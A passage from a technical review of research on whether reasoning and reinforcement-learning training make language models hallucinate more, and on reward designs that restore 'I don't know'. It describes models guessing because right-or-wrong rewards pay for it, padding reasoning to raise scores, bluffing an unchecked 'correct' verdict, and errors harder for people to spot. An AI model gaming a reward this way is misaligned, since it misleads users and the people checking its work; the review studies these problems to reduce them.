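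A higher score on SWE-bench Verified means that more patches pass their tests, but METR's maintainers rejected many passing patches. *Agentic Rubrics* comes closest to judging maintainability because its criteria flag unnecessary edits, but Scale Labs validates the rubrics by their agreement with tests. A rubric adds less to the tests when it agrees with them more closely. Patches that pass every test but get a low rubric score are therefore the useful cases for judging maintainability, and a maintainer should read a sample of them to check whether the rubric is right.

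A developer who puts a rubric in the reward can save money by applying it only to programs that pass their tests, which the product formula requires anyway. The rubric should cap length or compare programs of similar length, because length easily sways AI judges. A separate reviewer should check the result and, like held-out tests, should never affect training.

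## Measuring whether reasoning training makes a model state more falsehoods

In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and reported that o3 hallucinated twice as often as the older o1 when asked about people. The new models' system card (OpenAI, 2025) gives results on two tests designed to draw out hallucinations. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions on varied subjects, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people.

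The accuracy and hallucination rates in the table come from OpenAI. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, assuming that both are shares of all the questions.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Attempted | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 63% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 92% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 84% | 57% |
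| SimpleQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 91% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 100% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.79 | 99% | 80% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less about the world. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. The company did not know the cause and called for more research.

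The comparison shows that one reasoning model stated more falsehoods than another, but not whether reinforcement learning makes a model hallucinate more, because o1 had also gone through large-scale reinforcement learning.

### How much of the rise comes from answering more often

Let $a$ be the share of questions a model attempts and $e$ the share of those attempts that are wrong, so that its hallucination rate is $ae$. The change from o1 to o3 then splits into two parts:

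$$a_{o3}e_{o3} - a_{o1}e_{o1} = (a_{o3} - a_{o1})\,e_{o1} + a_{o3}\,(e_{o3} - e_{o1})$$

On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate was 17 points higher than o1's. o3 attempted 92% of the questions, and if it had got the same share of its attempts wrong as o1 did, its rate would have been only 7 points higher. The other 10 points come from o3 getting a larger share of its attempts wrong.

o3 may still have done as well as o1 on the questions that o1 attempted. If it gave 47 right and 16 wrong answers on those 63 questions, as o1 did, then its other 29 attempts produced 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. o1 had declined those 29 questions, so they were probably harder, and an error share of 59% on them would not be surprising. Alternatively, o3 may have done worse than o1 on the easier questions. Settling this would require results for each question, and the system card contains only totals.

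OpenAI doesn't state the denominator, so these figures depend on an assumption. The two rates can't both be shares of attempts, because o1's PersonQA rates would then add up to 1, not 0.63. But accuracy could be a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempts. In that case, o1 attempted 56% of the questions and o3 attempted 88%, and the share of attempts that were wrong rose from 16% to 33%. More attempts would then explain much less of the rise.

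Whether o3's behaviour is worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the first reading, o3 gives 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions than o1. If the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 70% of the benefit of a right one, o1 is the better model for these questions.

### Accuracy after each kind of training

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with versions that don't reason. (This is a different team from the one that rewarded code for passing MyPy.) They tested the models on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an older and easier quiz, and had another model grade the answers.

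| Training | Comparison model | Reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT and RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
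| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
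| SFT only | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| SFT only | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with both SFT and RL improved on both tests. The RL-only models mostly got worse, and all five SFT-only models had a lower average over the two tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that training with both reduces hallucination and that training with only one increases it.

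The evidence for the full pipeline is weaker than it appears in the table. Qwen3-32B is a single model with reasoning switched on or off, so that row measures the effect of reasoning, not of training. R1 is not a direct continuation of V3, and GLM-4-Z1-9B did not start from GLM-4-9B. Only the GLM-4-32B row compares a pretrained model with the result of the whole pipeline. Its 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA could be chance, but its 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA is too large for that. The RL-only rows compare the same model before and after RL, and two of them contain the largest TriviaQA losses in the table.

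A more basic problem is that the table reports accuracy, while the paper is about hallucination. The grader could mark an answer as right, wrong or not attempted, but the published results count only the right ones. A model that declines a question therefore gets the same score as one that invents an answer. By this measure, o3 would look less prone to hallucination than o1 on PersonQA, because its accuracy was 0.59 and o1's was 0.47.

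### Loops and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues also described two ways the reasoning models went wrong that they did not find in the ordinary models. In flaw repetition, a model keeps restating the same mistaken idea in slightly different words. When asked what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* said about fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated one incorrect quotation and never gave an answer.

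The other habit is giving an answer that doesn't match the reasoning. When asked who founded a band called the Red Hot Peppers, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled on the expected answer, Freddie Keppard, in its reasoning but then answered "Fred Hager".

An AI judge counted both habits among the wrong answers of one model of each kind:

| Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
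|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| RL only | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| SFT only | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Both habits were more common in DeepMath-Zero, the RL-only model, than in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had full training. DeepMath-Zero is also much smaller, which could explain part of the difference. Even in DeepMath-Zero, these habits account for at most 22% of the wrong answers on SimpleQA, so most errors have some other cause.

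One might expect the mismatch from training that rewards the final answer without checking whether it follows from the reasoning. A model that gets stuck in a loop and never stops reasoning is also marked wrong, even though it makes no false claim to the user. The three RL-only models may therefore have lost some of their accuracy without stating more falsehoods.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain the losses either. Yao and colleagues measured how far four models' parameters moved from their starting values. DeepMath-Zero's parameters moved the least, about 1/290 as far as GLM-4-Z1-32B's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA while GLM-4-Z1-32B gained.

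They also measured calibration, treating the agreement among a model's ten answers to the same question as its confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose from about 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from about 0.112 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The last figure is close to the fully trained model's.

Yao and colleagues also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer would be right. They report that the probes did worse on the RL-only and SFT-only models, but this result is best left aside because the table of probe accuracies may contain the wrong numbers. Nine of its ten values are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. One probe has an accuracy of 15.5% on a yes-or-no question, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

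### The opposite conclusion from Li and Ng

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models and concluded that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination. The survey by Hu and colleagues sets the two papers against each other and treats the effect of full training as an open debate. The papers disagree about the same two models:

| Test | What it counts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
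|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | Correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | Correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Answers judged truthful | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval-QA (Li and Ng) | Correct choices between two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA, in Chinese (Li and Ng) | Answers judged truthful | 59.1% | 51.1% |

Since the models are the same, this disagreement must come from the tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mostly measure how many facts a model can recall, and guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and a noncommittal answer counts as truthful. A model that answers more often can therefore score higher on SimpleQA and TriviaQA but lower on TruthfulQA. The counts of unattempted questions showed that R1 answers more often than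 V3.

HaluEval-QA has a different problem. The model has to pick the correct one of two candidate answers, so random guessing would score 50%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, scored 38.4%. The false candidates may have misled R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but more likely many of its replies broke the required format or never reached an answer. Li and Ng's method would count those failures as hallucinations.

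Four of the six reasoning models in Li and Ng's comparison are R1-Distill models, which were trained with SFT but not RL. Li and Ng group them with the RL-trained models because they reason in a similar way. Yao and colleagues also found that such models got worse, so the two papers agree about them. The other two pairs, V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, could show what happens after RL, but neither isolates the RL stage.

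Another pair of models in Li and Ng's results shows the opposite pattern. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, by 3.4 points on TruthfulQA, 7.6 on HaluEval-QA and 2.9 on HalluQA. Li and Ng based their conclusion on six other pairs.

Li and Ng also give theoretical reasons why outcome-only rewards might cause hallucination. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, the variance of its training signal, relative to the square of its average, is about

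$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This value is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. On hard questions, most samples therefore teach the model nothing, and the rare successes change it abruptly. Li and Ng argue that the model must keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and so produces more false ones. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a reward of zero every time, so training doesn't push it toward a different answer.

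The last argument explains how an existing error can survive training, but not how training would create new ones. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less varied, which is hard to reconcile with the argument about variety. None of the three arguments predicts what happens on factual questions when the training covers only maths.

### Rewarding true statements in the reasoning

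Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to mistakes in its intermediate reasoning. Their remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. A checking model gives a sentence 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. For a trace of $N$ sentences with scores $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the reward is

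$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of four sentences are supported, one is neutral and one is false, the reasoning adds 0.25.

FSPO then adjusts the advantage of each sentence separately, which outcome-only GRPO can't do. A false sentence in a successful output gets a negative advantage instead of a positive one, and a supported sentence in an unsuccessful output gets a positive advantage instead of a negative one.

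The method can reinforce a true sentence more strongly in a wrong answer than in a right one. In the earlier group of eight answers with five correct, a right answer had an advantage of +0.77 and a wrong one −1.29. If we leave the sentence scores out of the reward, a true sentence would get +1.29 in a wrong answer but only +0.77 in a right one. A model could also raise its average score by padding its reasoning with true but irrelevant statements.

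Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions with supporting passages and about 8,000 maths problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

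These gains are large, but the table compares trained models with untrained ones, and any training with a fixed answer format could improve the HaluEval scores. A separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Base controls for this by comparing FSPO with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO that adds the sentence scores to the reward. FSPO did better than both on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, so changing the advantage of individual sentences helped more than only changing the reward for the whole output.

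Each run took about 24 hours on four H100 processors, which would cost about $190 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Adding factual questions improved HaluEval accuracy only up to 2,000 questions, and using 8,000 lowered the maths score.

### Rewarding steps that the answer needs

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that checking for truth is not enough, because a chain of true statements can be irrelevant to the question. Their method checks whether each sentence uses the facts needed for the answer. They trained models on multi-step questions that come with a set of documents. Some questions are missing a necessary document, and for those the correct response is "I don't know".

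A hallucination here is any wrong answer, including any attempt to answer a question whose evidence is missing, even if the attempt is close to the truth. For example, a GRPO-trained model answered "Haiti" when asked where an uprising in the Haitian Revolution took place. The expected answer had been Saint-Domingue, the colony that became Haiti, but the document naming it was missing, so the reply counted as a hallucination.

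The reward depends on how the model performed before training. If $x_0$ was its rate of correct responses and $y_0$ its hallucination rate, then

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{for a correct response} \\ 0 & \text{for declining an answerable question} \\ -x_0 & \text{for a hallucination} \end{cases}$$

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had rates of 59.2% and 16.3% on MuSiQue, the training dataset, so a correct response earns 0.163 and a hallucination is penalized 0.592. On a question known to be answerable, the model should answer only if it is at least 78% likely to be right. A model that hallucinated more before training would have a lower threshold.

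A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, checks whether each sentence uses the required evidence. Training reinforces only the sentences that do when an output has a positive advantage, and discourages only those that don't when the advantage is negative. FaithRL therefore neither rewards nor penalizes a good step in a failed attempt, whereas FSPO would reward it.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions and compared it with FSPO, which they trained using Li and Ng's code. The figures are averages over the three sets.

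| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: hallucinated | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| FSPO | 73.0% | 11.8% | 66.0% | 18.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Outcome-only GRPO reduced the average hallucination rate in both models, contrary to the claim that this kind of reward generally makes hallucination worse. However, the answer key accepted "I don't know" for the questions with missing evidence, so the models could earn a reward by declining to answer, which most maths and coding rewards don't allow.

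On the answerable MuSiQue questions, where declining to answer earned no reward, Qwen's results look more like o3's. GRPO raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 65.9% and its hallucination rate from 19.7% to 23.5%. But the share of its attempted answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 26%, so its hallucination rate rose only because it answered more often. On the answerable questions in the other two datasets, its hallucination rate fell.

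FSPO greatly reduced hallucination in Llama but slightly increased it in Qwen, which shows that checking facts in the reasoning won't reliably reduce false answers on every model and task. This doesn't contradict Li and Ng's results, because the task differs from their tests, in which the model gets no documents.

Most of FaithRL's reduction in hallucination for Qwen came from the reward for the final response. Adding that reward alone to GRPO cut hallucination from 14.4% to 8.8% but also lowered correct responses from 82.8% to 79.8%. Adding only the sentence checks cut hallucination to 12.0% and lowered correct responses to 77.8%. Together they cut hallucination to 7.3% and kept nearly all the accuracy. A developer who can't check every sentence could therefore get much of the reduction by penalising wrong answers more than refusals.

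FaithRL raised the share of Qwen's sentences that used the required evidence from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while GRPO left it about the same. Some rise was expected, because FaithRL trains the model on this very measure. A better sign is that the FaithRL version also got 86.9% correct on school maths, against 72.3% for the GRPO version, although neither had trained on it.

FaithRL used 113.2 GPU-hours, 13.7% more than GRPO's 99.6. Preparing the data is likely to be a greater burden than the extra GPU time, because every training question needs a list of the facts required to answer it. Such lists exist for some research datasets but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

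### Fewer errors that are harder to spot

Even if a model makes fewer false statements after training, the ones that remain may be harder to notice. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that answer questions about images. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with a reward for accuracy alone, and its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 77.3%.

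They then had the original and trained models describe images, and picked out 100 sentences with errors from each. Ten people compared the sentences with the images without knowing which model had written them. They caught 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of the trained model's. A photograph easily shows that a sky described as clear is cloudy, but it may not show whether a boat is wooden.

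If people missed errors at the same rates on the original questions, about 12 of every 100 answers would have contained an uncaught error before training and 9 after it. The trained model would therefore still mislead people less often, but its accuracy score would slightly overstate how much a reader can trust each unchecked statement. The comparison used only 100 sentences per model, so the choice of sentences could explain part of the difference in detection.

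Pang and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising wrong answers more heavily on questions where people had often failed to spot the error. They had to stop dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, because that would have cancelled the extra penalty. The new reward raised accuracy slightly further, to 79.0%, and people caught 77.2% of the remaining errors. The method needs human judgements to set the penalties, so the researchers recruited 65 volunteers.

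### Leading models since o3

Figures for OpenAI's later models suggest that the 2025 rise did not continue, but they come from different tests. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable's report of OpenAI's figures, gives average hallucination rates for three reasoning models. The website Aigazine gives two other measures for the same models, from prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

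| Model | Hallucination rate (*GPT‑5.2*) | Incorrect claims (Aigazine) | Responses with a major error (Aigazine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 is best on every measure, but GPT-5.1 is better than GPT-5 on the first and worse on the other two. The error rate also depends greatly on whether it is counted per claim or per response. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight independent claims will contain an error about 6% of the time. A company could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

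None of these figures are directly comparable to o3's 33% on PersonQA. OpenAI designed that test to elicit hallucinations, and ordinary conversations contain many easier questions. Access to web search can also change the results substantially.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, keeps its error rate low partly by declining to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that on a multilingual test of facts the model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and chose "Unsure" on 55.2%. If the remaining answers were correct, it attempted about 45% of the questions and got 27% of those wrong. That is close to o1's error share on PersonQA, though the questions are different. In another test, the model rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

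Defenders of newer models with high hallucination rates raise two reasonable objections to tests without web search. Models can normally look facts up, and a test that records only whether a model attempted a question gives no credit for a cautious answer such as "I think it was 1911, but I'm not sure". However, users also ask questions when search is off or finds nothing, and a wrong date is still an error even if the model says it is unsure.

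OpenAI's models reportedly improved steadily from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on an internal test made from ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations. Such a test can exaggerate progress, because a new model will probably do better on prompts chosen for an older model's failures even if it makes just as many errors elsewhere. A fair test would also include prompts that the older model answered correctly.

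OpenAI's reporting on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes comparisons harder. Fortune (2026) found a disclaimer in the company's announcement that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any setting for how long the model reasons. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain its evaluations, which include an internal hallucination benchmark. If a company takes its best accuracy from one setting and its lowest hallucination rate from another, users can't get both at once, and readers can't combine the two figures to work out how often the model declined to answer.

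## Restoring a model's willingness to say it does not know

A model that doesn't know an answer can avoid a false statement by writing "I don't know". Reasoning models often seem to have lost this habit. Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 left far fewer factual questions unattempted than V3. OpenAI's o3 also declined fewer questions about people than o1. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, but a short calculation shows that a right-or-wrong reward favors guessing over admitting ignorance.

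A guess with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p$, while "I don't know" gets none, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it picks a date at random.

### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) include this calculation in a larger argument that begins with pretraining. A model that has learned the statistics of its training text will state some falsehoods even if the text contains none, because no pattern separates a true birthday from a plausible false one. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

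Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because developers choose models by their test scores, and most tests give no credit for declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last two columns show what each model would score per 100 questions if graders deducted 1 or 3 points for every wrong answer.

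| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy alone, but it gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

### Deriving the penalty

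Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer earn $-L$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, set $L/(1+L)$ equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a confidence threshold of $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. A model that is 60% sure would average $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ by answering, so it should decline. A model that is 80% sure would average $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so it should answer. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, a misprint that would put the threshold at 0.67.) A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

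Giving a reward of $t$ for "I don't know" and zero for a wrong answer creates the same threshold. Standard GRPO computes the same advantages under both schemes, because their rewards differ only by a shift and a rescaling, which the advantage formula removes.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating the weight limit of a lift. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that an unsure model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when they do. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero,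 which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

A simple remedy improved scores without any training. The model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This takes three model calls instead of one. The method reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

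### Refusals before and after training

Those experiments changed the scoring but not the training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models stop declining to answer. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems, rewarding correct answers, and tested each model on three sets of unanswerable questions before and after this training.

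Training reduced refusals in all four models on all three question sets. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 30% of 600 human-labelled unanswerable maths word problems from a collection called UMWP. After training, it declined 8%.

None of the training problems was deliberately unanswerable. The reward favoured answering problems that had answers, and the models began answering unanswerable ones too.

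### Adding unanswerable problems

To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter existing problems so that they looked normal but had no solution. In one example from o3-mini's instructions, a girl runs a 5-kilometre race, and her parents give her $10 for the first kilometre and double the amount for each further one. The altered version leaves out the length of the race. The model received a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

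The table compares ordinary training with training on the mixture. The top three rows show the share of unanswerable questions each model declined, and the rest show accuracy on answerable maths.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (maths) | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
| SelfAware (facts) | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
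| Altered problems | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Minerva | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| AMC23 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

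The paper misprints two of the differences, so anyone reusing these results is better off calculating them from the rates. Llama lost 0.04 on GSM8K, not the printed 0.01, and the 1.5B model gained 0.19 on SelfAware, not the printed 0.15.

The repair clearly worked on unanswerable maths for the three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the UMWP problems, compared with 30% before any reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell by 5 points on GSM8K and 7 on AMC23. The AMC23 drop is only about three of 40 questions, but all four models lost accuracy on that test.

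Training with 10% unanswerable problems did not teach the 1.5B model to decline them. It declined only 4% of UMWP and 1% of the altered problems, and still lost 10 points on AMC23. One likely reason is that the model almost never declined a maths problem before this training. Each training step used 1,024 problems with one attempt each, so about 100 attempts per step were on unanswerable problems. If the model declined one in a thousand of those, there would have been only one refusal to reward every ten steps. With 30% unanswerable problems, its average refusal rate rose to about 0.9, with little loss of accuracy.

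The size of the mixture also sets a hidden threshold. Suppose that a share $m$ of the problems is unanswerable and a model can't tell which ones. Declining earns $m$ on average, and answering earns $(1-m)p$, where $p$ is the chance of solving an answerable problem. Declining pays more if

$$p < \frac{m}{1-m}$$

When 1% of training problems are unanswerable, a model that can't identify them should decline only if its chance of solving an answerable problem is below 1%. The threshold rises to 11% when 10% are unanswerable and 43% when 30% are, and at 50% the model never gains by answering. Real models can partly tell the problems apart, but the results follow this pattern. Training with 1% unanswerable problems changed little, while training with 50% lowered Llama's average accuracy from about 0.36 to 0.25.

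Some of the altered problems were also still answerable. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations were sound, so for roughly one in eight altered problems, training may have rewarded the model for declining to answer something it could have solved.

A more basic limit of the repair is that it gives no reward for "I don't know" on a problem that has an answer, however hard the problem is. A model that can identify such problems therefore still has an incentive to guess.

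### A three-level reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the reward for every question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, so answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

In the earlier GRPO example of six guesses and two refusals, this changes each refusal's advantage from −0.38 under the right-or-wrong reward to +0.71 when one guess is right. The right guess gets +2.12 and each wrong guess gets −0.71, so the guesses average −0.24. If no guess is right, each refusal gets +1.73, whereas the model would have learned nothing under the right-or-wrong reward.

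Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with each kind of reward. They then tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents to consult. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
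| With documents | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| With documents | Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |
| Without documents | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Without documents | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Without documents | Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated almost all refusals. Because the two rewards differ in little else, this is good evidence that the reward was responsible.

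When given documents, the model trained with the three-level reward gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and declined about 37 more. If its answers to the other questions stayed the same, it would have got only about a fifth of those 37 right, well below the 50% threshold, so most of the new refusals were justified. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

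They also varied the reward for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining $a$, answering earns more on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. The last column shows their results on CRAG with documents, rescored for a user who loses 3 points for a wrong answer.

| Pay for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
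|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for saying "I don't know" is best, but their score subtracts 1 for a wrong answer, just as the training reward does with that setting. If the score subtracts 3 instead, a reward of 0.5 is best. A developer should therefore decide how much a wrong answer counts against the model before choosing the reward.

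Rewarding a model more for declining hard questions than for declining easy ones can backfire in GRPO, according to *TIAR* (2026). Higher rewards for refusals raise the group's average reward, so a rare right answer to a hard question exceeds that average by less and gets a smaller advantage. In the paper's test, such a scheme lowered accuracy by 0.76% compared with the fixed reward. *TIAR* therefore keeps the reward unchanged and adjusts the advantage of refusals afterwards.

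### When an unchecked answer takes over

A three-level reward gives credit for "I don't know" without any check on whether the model really doesn't know. Bottman and Oblomkov studied the general case, in which one response always gets a reward and another gets one only if it passes a check.

In their main code experiment, the model reads a Python function and gives a verdict. "Correct" earns $b$, and nothing checks it. "Buggy" must come with an input on which the function fails, and earns $r$ if a program confirms the failure. On a faulty function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so honesty should survive if

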